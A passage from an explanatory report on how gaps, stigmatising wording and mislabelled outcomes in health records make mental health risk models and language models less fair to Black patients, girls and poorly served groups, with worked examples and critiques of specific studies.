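This is the most direct evidence that free text can have the same gaps as codes, because the researchers controlled what the providers saw. The study is small for one that compares several combinations of race and gender. Providers watching a video know they are in a study, and they have no earlier notes to consult and no other patients waiting. These conditions might make them more or less careful than usual, so the experiment establishes the direction of the difference better than its size in everyday practice.

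Fairfax and Wilder are mainly concerned with language models that extract mental health problems from notes. Such a model could make no errors and still find fewer problems among Black patients, because providers had written fewer down.

### Wording that counts against the patient

Notes also differ in tone. Researchers call wording stigmatising when it blames patients, doubts them or labels them by their condition, as "junkie" does. Estimates of how common it is vary widely. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a study that found it in 42.8% to 59.1% of clinical notes of several types. A Johns Hopkins team that searched 13 million notes for terms that undermine a patient's credibility found them in only 0.82%, according to HealthDay's *EHR notes reveal potential racial bias in doctors' perception of patient credibility*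 (2025). The Johns Hopkins definition is much narrower, so a claim that notes are "full of" stigma should state its definition.

Medical Economics' *Clinicians more often question credibility of Black patients in medical notes* reports that the odds of finding these terms were 29% higher in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients. The odds were 50% higher for terms that question a patient's competence. When a phrase appears in fewer than one note in a hundred, a 29% increase in the odds adds only about two such notes per thousand. But the average patient in the study had eight or nine notes, and a single occurrence in any of them could affect a model that reads the whole history.

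Those notes came from all kinds of care, and the differences may be larger in notes about people with psychiatric and addiction problems. In *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, notes about Black patients were 0.7 percentage points more likely to contain stigmatising wording across the full sample, but 2.2 points more likely among patients with a substance use disorder. The American Psychiatric Association's *Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes* (2024) describes research on people with opioid use disorder, which found such wording more often in the records of those who were older, female or not White.

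Having a mental illness also changes how other doctors write about a patient. *Physician Attitudes Embedded Within Electronic Medical Records* compared internal medicine notes about 511 people with serious mental illness and 511 people without, matched for age, sex and race. Negative attitudes appeared in 18.0% of the notes about patients with serious mental illness and 11.7% of the notes about the others. Doubts about the patient's credibility appeared in 5.1% and 1.8%, respectively. But the doctors complimented the patients with mental illness about twice as often (16.8% against 8.0%). They seem to have reacted more strongly to these patients, both favorably and unfavorably.

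*Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (Valentine, Lepow and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of psychiatric notes themselves. The researchers took the first emergency psychiatric note of each of 29,005 patients at a large medical centre, all diagnosed with schizophrenia or a related disorder, bipolar disorder, depression, anxiety or a trauma disorder. They instructed Mistral, a language model, to imagine being the patient reading each sentence and to label the sentence negative, neutral or positive. They used the share of negative sentences as their measure of a patient's exposure to clinician bias.

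Patients whose notes had a high share of negative sentences had significantly higher odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis, and Black men with such notes had the highest odds. When Valentine and colleagues added this share to their statistical model, the association between race and diagnosis weakened. They interpret this as evidence that biased descriptions account for part of the racial difference in diagnosis.

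A simpler explanation for at least some of this is that the measure probably picks up severity of illness as well as bias. The study's definition of a negative description includes remarks on poor insight, poor judgement and poor self-care, which psychiatrists routinely assess and psychosis often impairs. An accurate and respectful note about a man who believes that his neighbours are poisoning him will probably contain many sentences that count as negative. The study's design does not separate severity from bias. Mistral's labels were also imperfect. In a check of 90 sentences against human judgement, 78% of the sentences it labelled negative were negative, and it found 70% of the negative ones.

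Whether a ranking model can use differences in tone matters more than why they exist. Valentine and colleagues cite earlier work in which measures of clinicians' attitudes improved predictions of readmission among patients with psychosis. A model trained on free text is therefore likely to learn tone, even if no one intended it to. Hostile wording might then raise a Black man's aggression score and lead to a wrong flag, while doubts about a woman's credibility might accompany fewer recorded symptoms and lower her depression score. None of these studies fed the wording into a ranking model to test this.

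Wording can also spread from one note to another. *Words Matter*, an analysis of the language in mental health records, cites experiments in which clinicians viewed a patient more negatively after reading a description in stigmatising language. If a clinician reads "manipulative" in the notes and then writes something similar, a model will count one opinion as two pieces of evidence.

### Missed anxiety in Cincinnati

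Researchers at Cincinnati Children's Hospital have traced the problem from the notes to the predictions. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise children who would later be diagnosed with anxiety, using only notes from before the diagnosis. *Communications Medicine* published the paper in March 2026, but the detailed figures here come from the preprint.

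The team chose children who received an anxiety diagnosis at age 5, 8, 10, 12 or 15, and built a separate model for each age. They matched each case with a control of the same sex, born within 30 days, who had no anxiety diagnosis at that point. Half of the boys and half of the girls were therefore cases, so a model could not improve its accuracy by predicting anxiety more often in girls. For each child, the team took up to 25 recent progress notes and records of phone calls. They then trained Clinical-BigBird, a language model already trained on medical text, to tell cases from controls.

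The model did not do this very well, with an average accuracy of 0.61, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss. At age 5, it flagged 61% of the boys who had no anxiety diagnosis. No service should rank children with models like these, but they can still show whether the same kind of notes works equally well for boys and girls.

Clinicians' notes did not supply what the codes leave out. The false negative rate was on average 0.09 higher for girls, so the models missed about nine more girls than boys for every 100 of each with anxiety. The false positive rate was not consistently higher for either sex. Predictions for girls were also less certain, with more of them close to the threshold.

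Ive and colleagues then compared the text and found that boys' notes were about 540 words longer on average and used different vocabulary. The team attributes much of this to where the children had received care. Girls' notes came mostly from general, developmental and behavioural paediatrics, whereas boys' notes often came from specialist departments such as neurology and gastroenterology, which have their own ways of writing. On this account, the models could miss more girls even if no clinician had described them carelessly.

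The difference in content between boys' and girls' notes is a more plausible explanation for the gap in missed cases than the difference in length. The vocabularies of boys' and girls' notes overlapped least at ages 5 and 15, the two ages with the widest gaps, although five age groups are too few to prove much. Length is a poor explanation because at age 15, when the gap was as wide as at any age, boys' notes averaged 3,935 words and girls' notes 3,908. The models could also process only 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per child. This cut the text to around 730 words for both sexes, so most of the boys' extra words never reached the model.

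### Editing the notes

The team tried two corrections to the text rather than the model. The first removed the least informative sentences. They gave each word a high score if it appeared often in one child's notes but rarely in other children's, so "myopia" would score high and "have" would score low. They then averaged the scores across each sentence and deleted the lowest-scoring 20% of sentences. The second correction neutralised gender by replacing names with "person1" and "he" or "she" with "they". After each change, they trained new models on the edited notes and tested them on the original ones.

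Neutralising names and pronouns did not narrow the gap, which widened very slightly on average. This is unsurprising because the matching had already made a child's sex useless for predicting anxiety, and replacing "she" with "they" does not change the fact that departments describe a stomach complaint differently. Deleting 20% of sentences at random had no consistent effect either.

Dropping the low-information sentences narrowed the average gap by 0.024, or 27%. Cincinnati Children's, in *International Team Advances Fairer, More Accurate AI for Children with Anxiety*, its summary of the published paper, says that the adjustments reduced bias by "up to 27%" while maintaining accuracy. But 27% is the average over the five ages, not the maximum. The results for each age varied enormously:

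| Age | Boys' false negative rate, before and after | Girls' false negative rate, before and after | Gap, before and after | Boys' false positive rate, before and after | Girls' false positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24, 0.34 | 0.37, 0.36 | 0.13, 0.02 | 0.61, 0.55 | 0.52, 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.62, 0.42 | 0.04, 0.00 | 0.14, 0.44 | 0.17, 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.36, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.14 | 0.37, 0.41 | 0.51, 0.43 |
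| 12 | 0.28, 0.39 | 0.36, 0.48 | 0.08, 0.09 | 0.48, 0.37 | 0.36, 0.26 |
| 15 | 0.42, 0.36 | 0.55, 0.43 | 0.13, 0.07 | 0.26, 0.44 | 0.24, 0.35 |

The gap between girls and boys narrowed most at age 5, where it almost closed, but mostly because the model missed many more boys. Girls were hardly any better off, so it would be strange to say the system had become fairer to them. Narrowing a gap by making results worse for the better-served group is called levelling down.

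At age 15, the correction reduced the share of girls with anxiety whom the model missed from 55% to 43%, and the model missed fewer boys too. But it flagged more teenagers of both sexes, including many more without an anxiety diagnosis, and accuracy for boys fell from 0.66 to 0.60. These changes were larger at age 8. They may be acceptable if a flag leads to a short conversation with a nurse. However, a service can always miss fewer people by lowering the threshold for a flag, so some of the improvement may have little to do with better text.

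At ages 10 and 12 the gap widened, and at 12 the model missed more children of both sexes. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. Each test set had between about 850 and 1,280 children, so there may have been only 150 to 230 five-year-old girls with anxiety, and a change of 0.01 would represent about two girls. The preprint's table gives no confidence intervals.

The results by race have the same weakness. The original models had a false negative rate about 0.05 higher for children of other races than for White children, and using both corrections together narrowed this gap by 0.034 on average. At age 10, however, the original model missed a larger share of the White children (0.42 against 0.33). After the corrections, the rate was 0.56 for both groups, so the model satisfied equal opportunity but missed more than half of the children with anxiety.

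Ive and colleagues have shown that models can perform worse for girls even when the data include plenty of girls, and that the content of the notes probably contributes. The evidence that editing the notes fixes the problem is much weaker.

### Language models with their own associations

The Cincinnati models learned to recognize signs of anxiety from local notes. A service can also use a general-purpose language model, without any local training, to give a diagnosis or a score from a note. The associations that such a model learned from its training text may include stereotypes about who gets which illness.

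In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this with 1,152 invented case descriptions. Each opened with the patient's gender, race or ethnicity, age, income, English proficiency and whether they lived in a city. Within each matched pair, only one of these details differed, and the clinical text was identical. Half of the cases clearly described anorexia nervosa. The others were ambiguous, with signs such as weight loss, poor appetite and social withdrawal. The team gave every case to ten models from five developers and asked for a single diagnosis.

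When the description was clear, the models diagnosed anorexia in practically every case, whoever the patient was. When it was ambiguous, the patient's race or ethnicity made a very large difference:

| Patient's race or ethnicity | Diagnosis of anorexia | Diagnosis of major depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latine | 7.4% | 71% |
| Asian | 46.4% | Less often than for White patients (odds ratio 0.50) |

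McCalla and colleagues write that Black patients were "over 6 times more likely" than White patients to be diagnosed with depression. That figure is an odds ratio (6.09), and the actual rates differ by a factor of 2.5, which is still alarming for a change of one word. All ten models were more likely to diagnose depression in Black patients than in White ones. Gender had less consistent effects, but some combinations of race and gender produced extreme results. The models diagnosed anorexia in 7 of 720 cases for Latine men and never diagnosed depression in White women.

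The experiment shows that the models' answers depended on race, which they should not. It does not show that the models were wrong about the Black patients and right about the White ones. In one of the ambiguous descriptions, the patient has flat mood, has lost motivation to eat and denies any preoccupation with food or weight, so depression is a reasonable answer. A real patient could end up in the wrong queue, since an eating disorder needs its own treatment and monitoring.

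The format probably exaggerates the effect. The models had to name one diagnosis, at a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer almost every time. If two diagnoses are almost equally likely according to the model, a small effect of the patient's race can change the answer completely. Asking for a list of possible diagnoses with probabilities might reveal a much smaller shift. A risk score would also normally preserve more of this uncertainty, though a small shift in the score can still move a patient across a threshold. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are also several generations old. The exact figures should not be applied to current models, but without a test there is no reason to assume that the problem has gone away.

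Research on real patients has mostly not examined this question. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 201 studies from 2019 to 2024 that used language models to detect mental health conditions. Its broad definition of these models includes older ones like BERT, which most of the studies used. Two thirds of the studies analysed social media posts, and only 10 used patient records. Just 43 gave any demographic information about the people in their data, and 5 raised the question of fairness between groups. As far as Bleuze and colleagues know, no health service uses any of the systems in routine care.

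This is a slight improvement. *Gender Bias When Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Anorexia Nervosa* describes an earlier review of 52 papers on language processing in mental health, which found none that reported results by demographic group. But even when a study reports results by group, social media posts are a poor guide to clinical notes, because people write their own posts, whereas a clinician decides what goes into a note.

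The Californian emergency study is therefore unusually valuable, since it tested a language model on real notes and broke the results down by age, sex, race and diagnosis. Adding LLaMA's scores and fuller structured data made performance more even across groups. This result is compatible with the eating disorder experiment because the tasks were very different. Edgcomb and colleagues asked LLaMA whether the notes described self-harm, which usually had a clear answer. McCalla and colleagues found that the models relied on race when the description was ambiguous but showed almost no bias in clear cases.

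If this holds for real notes, language models will be least fair to the patients whose notes contain the least detail. Fairfax and Wilder's experiment gives some reason to expect that more of these patients will be Black. A hospital could check for this unfairness fairly easily by changing only the stated race in a sample of its own notes and comparing the scores, as long as the sample included short and vague notes as well as detailed ones.

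## How does a missing record turn into a low score?

When a clinician doesn't record a problem, the model usually still calculates a score from the rest of the patient's record, which looks like that of a healthier person. How unfair the ranking becomes depends largely on why the entries are missing and how the developers handled the gaps.

### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel, 2025) gives the standard definitions. Suppose a service wants a depression questionnaire score for every patient, but a third of the scores are missing.

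If a computer fault deletes a third of the scores, the data are missing completely at random. The loss is unrelated to the patients, so the remaining scores are a smaller but fair sample.

If the service sent out the questionnaire only in English, more scores will be missing for patients who speak other languages. The data are "missing at random" if the record gives each patient's language and the missing scores are typical of patients with that language. The name is misleading because the gaps follow a pattern. The term means that recorded information fully explains the pattern, so an analyst can correct for it.

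If the most depressed patients could not face filling in the form, the data are "missing not at random", which means that whether a score is missing depends on the score itself or on something else that nobody recorded. An analyst cannot fix this using the recorded data alone, because the scores that would reveal the problem are missing.

Gaps in health records are usually at least partly of this last kind. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways in which medical care leaves more gaps for some groups than for others. People with poor access to care have fewer visits and tests. Guidelines based on one group's symptoms may not prompt doctors to investigate another group's. Doctors may also record a result only when they expect it to be abnormal, which makes the data missing not at random by definition.

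Gaps due to poor access or unsuitable guidelines can count as missing at random, but only if the record contains everything that led to them. Mental health records rarely do, since ethnicity is often missing and there is no field for distrust of doctors. It is therefore safest to assume that a gap is related to something unrecorded. Nobody can confirm this from the records alone, because they can look the same whether values are missing at random or not at random.

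Research on missing data has concentrated on data missing completely at random, which rarely occurs in practice. *Moving Beyond Medical Statistics*, a review of 46 reports on methods for health records, found that 29 dealt with this case. Researchers favor it partly because it makes a method's accuracy easy to test.

### What an absent code could mean

A missing questionnaire score shows up as a blank, but a missing diagnosis does not, because a record lists only the diagnoses that someone has entered. Developers typically turn this list into yes-or-no features and put "no" for every absent code. That "no" can describe a person with no illness, an ill person who never visited, or an ill person who visited but had no diagnosis recorded. The diagnosis may also be recorded at another institution, especially for poorer patients, who *Bias in medical AI* reports are more likely to receive care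 at several institutions.

Developers often handle missing records with a simple rule. *Prediction and diagnosis of depression using machine learning with electronic health records*, a review of depression models, describes one study that counted patients with no recorded smoking status as non-smokers and another that removed everyone with less than a year and a half of visit history. The first rule treats missing information as a fact about the patient. The second excludes many of the people whose scores would be least reliable, so the model's published accuracy does not cover them.

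Adding the number of visits as a feature helps a little, because the model can then distinguish a patient who had 20 visits without getting a depression code from one who had no visits at all. But people who rarely see a doctor are healthier on average, so the model will probably learn to give them low scores anyway. Visit counts also don't help patients who see a doctor regularly but whose illness isn't recorded, like the Pakistani mothers in Bradford whose GPs missed their depression or anxiety.

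### Two groups with the same need

The effect on scores is easy to calculate in a simple case with two groups of 1,000 patients, each including 200 in need. Group A is the group used earlier to illustrate the accuracy measures. In group A, 80% of the people in need have a diagnosis code, compared with 50% in group B. In both groups, 5% of the people not in need also have a code.

| | Group A | Group B |
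|---|---|---|
| In need, with a code | 160 | 100 |
| In need, without a code | 40 | 100 |
| Not in need, with a code | 40 | 40 |
| Not in need, without a code | 760 | 760 |
| Share of coded patients in need | 80% | 71.4% |
| Share of uncoded patients in need | 5% | 11.6% |

If the service flags everyone with a code, it finds 160 people in need in group A (80% sensitivity) and 100 in group B (50%). It therefore fails equal opportunity, even though the false positive rate is 5% in both groups.

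Suppose a developer trains one model on all 2,000 patients, with the code as its only feature. Of the 1,660 patients without a code, 140 are in need, so the model gives each of them a risk of 8.4%. That is too high for group A, where the actual rate is 5%, and too low for group B, where it is 11.6%. The model gives every patient with a code a risk of 76.5%. The average score is 22% in group A and 18% in group B, although 20% of each group is in need.

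Several common checks would miss this. The model is perfectly calibrated across all 2,000 patients. An auditor who looked only at flagged patients would find that 71% of those in group B were in need, compared with 80% in group A, and might conclude that the model flags group B too readily.

Telling the model which group each patient belongs to would correct the scores, but it would change who gets care only if staff had time to call more than the 340 patients with codes, who would still come first. Without that extra time, sensitivity would stay at 80% and 50%. With another 100 calls, staff would find about eight people in need if they chose at random from all uncoded patients, and about 12 if they chose from uncoded patients in group B. The model still could not identify which 100 of group B's 860 uncoded patients need help, because nothing in its data distinguishes them. Finding them requires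 new information, such as answers to a questionnaire.

The example favors the model by assuming that the developer knows who is really in need. In practice, the labels come from records with gaps of their own.

### When related entries disappear together

Real models have many features, so they may be able to work around a missing code. If a patient's record lacks a diabetes diagnosis but includes an insulin prescription, the model still has a strong clue. In *Mining for Equitable Health* (2023), a study of intensive-care records, Emily Getzen, Qi Long and colleagues tested how much such clues help.

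Getzen and Long told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that researchers usually don't know what or how much is missing from a real record. Their team therefore deleted varying amounts of data from real records to imitate different levels of access to care. They used a medical knowledge graph, a map of which events tend to go together, to delete related entries as a set. For example, the record of someone who never saw a doctor about diabetes would lose both the diagnosis and the insulin.

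Deleting data worsened predictions more for groups that tend to have less access to care or to seek less of it. In models that predicted future diagnoses of high blood pressure and diabetes, the harm was greater for Black patients than for White patients. Deleting related events together also did more harm than deleting events at random. Tests that delete events at random therefore make models look more robust than they are, because they leave clues that would be missing from the records of real patients with poor access to care.

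None of the published results concerns mental illness, and the size of the harm depends on how much data the team chose to delete. But the reasoning applies at least as well to depression, because a patient whose GP never recognised it will usually have no diagnosis, no antidepressant prescription and no referral to therapy.

Juhn and colleagues' study of children with asthma, summarised by Razzano (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, provides some evidence from gaps that arose naturally. In the study, 41% of poorer children had missing records, compared with 24% of better-off children. The model's balanced error rate (the average of its false negative and false positive rates) was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for the rest. Razzano concludes that the gaps drive the bias. They may well contribute,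 but poorer children differ in other ways that could also make their asthma harder to predict.

### The Birmingham crisis model

The model that Garriga and colleagues built in Birmingham shows how gaps in patients' records affect their scores in a real mental health service. The model is several years old and uses data from 2012 to 2018, but few psychiatric models have such detailed published results on sparse records.

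The model's overall AUC was 0.797. A simple model that used only diagnosis and the time since the last crisis reached 0.746, and one designed to imitate doctors' decisions reached 0.736. Most of the model's accuracy came from the trust's records of its own past contact with patients. When Garriga and colleagues reduced the model to eight features, all based on crises, contacts and hospital stays, the AUC fell only to 0.781.

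The team used XGBoost, an algorithm that builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. XGBoost accepts blanks, so the team left them in. For a feature such as the number of weeks since the last hospital stay, a blank means that the trust has no record of a stay. At each branch of a tree, the algorithm sends patients with a blank to whichever side better fits the training data, which is how the absence of a recorded event came to lower a patient's score.

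A patient's score could also fall because nothing new had entered the record. A crisis raised the score for about 29 weeks and lowered it after that. A referral raised it for about 25 weeks, a missed appointment for 16 and an unplanned contact for two. So a man who stopped attending after a crisis would move down the list in time, whether he had recovered or had given up on the service. Missing appointments would slow his fall, but only while the team kept booking them.

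The model was much worse at ranking patients who had no recent records. For patients with at least one record in the previous month, the AUC was 0.765. It was about 7% lower after three months without records, 13% lower after six months and 20% lower, at 0.617, after a year. The length of a patient's history mattered far less. The AUC was 0.794 for patients who had first come to the trust in the past six months and 0.816 for those who had first come at least five years earlier.

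The AUC was below the overall 0.797 both for recently seen patients and for those with no records for a year, probably because part of the overall AUC came from ranking recently seen patients above those whom nobody had seen for months. That comparison can't be made within either group. A model can therefore have a fairly good overall AUC even if it barely distinguishes which long-absent patients are in trouble.

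Sparse records may also help explain the model's lower AUC for Black patients, which Garriga and colleagues left unexplained. Differences in diagnosis are another possibility, since the model was slightly less accurate for mood disorders and schizophrenia than for most other conditions. A sensible first step would be to compare Black and White patients whose last contact was equally recent. If the gap disappeared, differences in recent contact would plausibly explain it.

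All these results come from patients the trust knew fairly well, with at least two recorded crises and more than three months of records. People with no crisis history and no recent contact would probably be even harder to rank.

### How clinicians used it, and what followed

Between November 2018 and May 2019, 60 clinicians, most of them nurses, in four community teams used the model's predictions. They disagreed with 7% of the predictions and found them useful in 64% of cases. In 19% of cases, they said the prediction had helped them try to prevent a crisis. One team, however, found no use for 71% of its predictions, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

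The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the tool reduced crises. A bigger problem for fairness is that clinicians reviewed only the patients at the top of the list. Nobody checked a sample of patients with low scores, the group that would include anyone the model had missed.

The Zero Suicide Alliance, in its account of the trust's wider crisis programme, reports that clinicians used the tools to identify patients who "may have been lost in the system". The model may have found some of them, but it ranked long-absent patients so inaccurately that it is a poor way to search for people who have dropped out of care. A list of patients nobody has seen for six months might work better.

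Koa Health, whose researchers led the work, said in *Groundbreaking machine learning algorithm accurately predicts mental health crises* that the next steps were to test the model in other health systems and run the larger studies needed for regulatory approval. Aleksandar Matic, one of the developers, later told LSE that a replication in the United States had produced consistent findings.

The company also described a follow-up study of 59,750 NHS patients' records in *Groundbreaking research reveals combining data supercharges mental health crisis prediction* (2023). The study found that a model using both structured data and clinical notes predicted relapses better than a model using either alone. João Guerreiro, a scientist at the company, cautioned that patients with more severe crises have more notes, which can bias a model.

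Newer models have similar limits on whom they cover. *From preconception risk to perinatal outcomes*, published in November 2026, describes a South London model that predicts depression and acute psychiatric care around childbirth. The researchers included only pregnancies in which the woman already had an active referral to the local mental health trust, so most women like the undiagnosed mothers in Bradford would have been left out.

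### Filling in missing values

Many algorithms, unlike XGBoost, cannot handle blanks. Developers who use them must either delete incomplete records or fill in the missing values, which is called imputation. The simplest method fills each blank with the average of the recorded values. Group-specific imputation uses the average for the patient's group. Multiple imputation estimates each missing value from the patient's other data, repeats this several times with some random variation, and combines the resulting predictions. Developers can also add a missingness indicator, a feature that records whether a value was originally blank.

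Group-specific imputation sounds fairer, since it avoids treating everyone like the majority. Whether it really is fairer depends on why the values are missing. Suppose the recorded scores on a depression questionnaire average 12 for all patients and 16 for group B, where a higher score means worse depression:

| Why scores are missing in group B | True average of the missing scores | Filling in 12 | Filling in 16 |
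|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic was often closed, regardless of how ill patients were | 16 | 4 points too low | Correct on average |
| Staff gave the form only to patients who looked very unwell | 8 | 4 points too high | 8 points too high |

If the clinic was often closed, filling in the overall average makes patients in group B look healthier than they are, and the model will tend to miss them. If staff gave the form only to patients who looked very unwell, filling in group B's average makes the rest of the group look much more depressed than they are, and the model will tend to flag them wrongly. The recorded scores are the same in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from them which method is better.

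Jeanselme and colleagues proved a general version of this result in an expanded 2023 edition of their paper. When a developer fills every blank in a group with one number, the average squared error is

(number filled in − true average of the missing values)² + variance of the missing values.

The variance is the same whichever number the developer picks, so only the first term matters. Group-specific averages are therefore worse whenever the true average of the missing values is closer to the overall average than to the group's recorded average. Nobody knows that true average, so Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that developers cannot make the choice from the data alone.

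They then ran 100 simulations for each of their three causes of missing data, with a minority group that made up about 1% of patients. The choice of imputation method hardly affected the overall AUC. But when the cause was poor access to care, switching between overall and group-specific averages changed the minority's AUC by more than 0.1. No method was the fairest for all three causes. Group-specific averages gave the smallest AUC gap between groups when access was poor, and ordinary multiple imputation gave the smallest when guidelines were unsuitable. When doctors recorded only what they expected to be abnormal, the fairest method was multiple imputation with group membership and missingness indicators.

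Indicators help when a blank carries information about the patient's health. If doctors skip a test because someone seems well, the indicator lets the model learn that a blank means lower risk. In the simulation of poor access, a blank carried no such information, and adding indicators made predictions for the minority worse. A real service will often have both kinds of blank. If most patients lack a test because they are well, the model will learn to lower the score for a blank, even for patients who could not get an appointment.

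### The same hospital, two answers

Jeanselme and colleagues also used a public American database of intensive-care records. They used the results of 67 laboratory tests from the first day to predict which of 36,296 adults would die within the following week. They then assumed the hospital could give priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest scores.

In the original paper, Jeanselme and colleagues compared multiple imputation with and without using patients' ethnicity to fill in missing values. The overall AUC was 0.738 with ethnicity and 0.742 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. But using ethnicity halved the prioritisation of Black patients and doubled the gap in false negative rates, to Black patients' disadvantage. A developer who compared only the overall AUCs would have had no reason to prefer either method.

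Simple averages produced a similar reversal in the expanded edition. The model missed a smaller share of high-risk Black patients than of other high-risk patients when missing values were filled in with overall averages, but a larger share when they were filled in with group-specific averages. Adding missingness indicators to multiple imputation raised the overall AUC to about 0.785, a much larger gain than any other change produced. With the indicators, the AUC gap between Black patients and others was the smallest of any method, but the gap between publicly and privately insured patients was the largest.

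Other work on these records also suggests that missingness indicators are powerful predictors. *Discovery of data quality issues in electronic health records*, a 2026 review, reports that when automated methods selected the most useful predictors, over 40% of those selected were missingness indicators. It also describes evidence that intensive-care staff measured White patients' blood pressure and oxygen more often than those of Black and Hispanic patients. A model can therefore learn much from how closely staff monitored a patient, which partly reflects how ill the patient was but also the patient's race or ethnicity.

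These results may not carry over directly to mental health. Intensive-care patients are under observation, so a blank in their records usually means that nobody ordered a particular test, whereas a blank in a community mental health record can mean months without any contact. Hospitals also record deaths much more reliably than anyone records depression. Jeanselme and colleagues claim only that developers cannot rule out the same patterns elsewhere without checking.

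### Is it fairer to delete incomplete records?

Some newer results conflict with these. Bhatti and colleagues created gaps in three widely used datasets on credit, criminal justice and income, and compared deleting incomplete records with several simple ways of filling in the missing values. The kind of missing data had no significant effect on fairness, and deletion gave the fairest results on average. Earlier studies cited by Jeanselme and colleagues had found that filling in averages was fairer than deletion.

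The datasets and fairness measures differ, so there may be no general answer. Bhatti and colleagues also left out multiple imputation, because it produces several completed datasets and there is no established way to combine fairness measures across them.

A developer can delete incomplete records from the training data, but the service must still rank patients whose records are incomplete. The model would then have to score them after learning only from people with more complete records.

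A more promising approach is to keep the information about which values are missing and correct for unfairness at the same time. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (2023) describes methods of this kind, which were both more accurate and fairer than filling in the missing values first. The paper cautions that using information about missingness can still do harm, and raises the question of whether a system should decline to classify people who have too many missing values. In a mental health service, declining to score a patient would help only if it prompted staff to contact them, because an unscored patient whom nobody contacts is no better off than one at the bottom of the list.

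Few developers examine how missing records affect scores. *Machine Learning and Public Health* (2025), a systematic review of algorithmic bias, found that 66% of the studies it assessed described their sampling and missing data in reasonable detail, but none examined whether missing data or exclusions affected some groups more than others.

Jeanselme and colleagues recommend that developers try several imputation methods and report how the results change for each group. This takes little extra work, since it needs no new data. They also advise developers to consider whether recording will change once the model is in use, as it did at Mersey Care. If staff record more carefully, a blank may no longer mean what it meant in the training data, but the model will keep scoring it the same way until someone retrains it.

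## What if the outcome the model learns is itself wrongly recorded?

The label can have gaps too, and these are harder to notice than gaps in the inputs. Developers test a model by comparing its predictions with the label, so missing inputs make the predictions look worse, but a prediction that repeats an error in the label is scored as correct.

The earlier example had two groups of 1,000 patients, with 200 people in need in each. In this version, the label is the diagnosis code. For simplicity, it leaves out the few people who had a code without being in need. Clinicians have recorded a code for 160 of the people in need in group A and 100 in group B, and the model flags exactly those patients.

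| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity measured against the records | 160 of 160, or 100% | 100 of 100, or 100% |
| False positive rate measured against the records | 0 of 840, or 0% | 0 of 900, or 0% |
| True sensitivity | 160 of 200, or 80% | 100 of 200, or 50% |

Judged by the recorded diagnoses, this model satisfies both equal opportunity and equalised odds. An audit using those records would score a better model lower. If a second model also flagged 50 of the people in group B whose condition nobody had diagnosed, its true sensitivity in that group would be 75%. But the auditor would count those 50 people as false positives, and the measured positive predictive value would fall from 100% to 67%.

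A model for postpartum depression that an American academic hospital was preparing to use may also have learned from a wrongly recorded outcome. In *Preparing for the bedside*, Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024) identified cases from diagnosis codes and a search of clinicians' notes. Among 8,007 deliveries in 2019, the recorded rate of postpartum depression for non-White patients was 0.48 times the rate for White patients. The model found 95% of the recorded cases, and the share it found was about 6 percentage points lower for non-White patients, within the 10 points that the team considered fair. Yet it flagged non-White patients 0.40 times as often as White patients.

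In a second dataset, from a network of medical centres, the two groups had nearly equal recorded rates of depression, and the model flagged them almost equally often. In both places, its flags followed the recorded diagnoses. Non-White patients at the first hospital may really have had less depression. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that if clinicians had under-diagnosed them, the model could perpetuate the disparity, and its equal error rates would not reveal this.

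### Cost

The best-known example of a misleading label comes from general medicine. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The study used the scores, insurance claims and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for this help and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

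The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, those costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

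Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of doctors and doctors' biases all reduce the care Black patients receive. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

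They also trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The chronic-condition model was less useful for controlling spending, because the patients in its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

Doctors made the final decisions about who joined the programme, but they corrected very little of the score's racial bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from each level of the score, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level.

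The researchers could show this because they had blood tests and blood pressure readings to compare with the scores. Depression has no blood test, so a mental health service that suspects its label is wrong will find it harder to prove the error. Even the number of chronic conditions is a proxy label, since it counts only recorded diagnoses.

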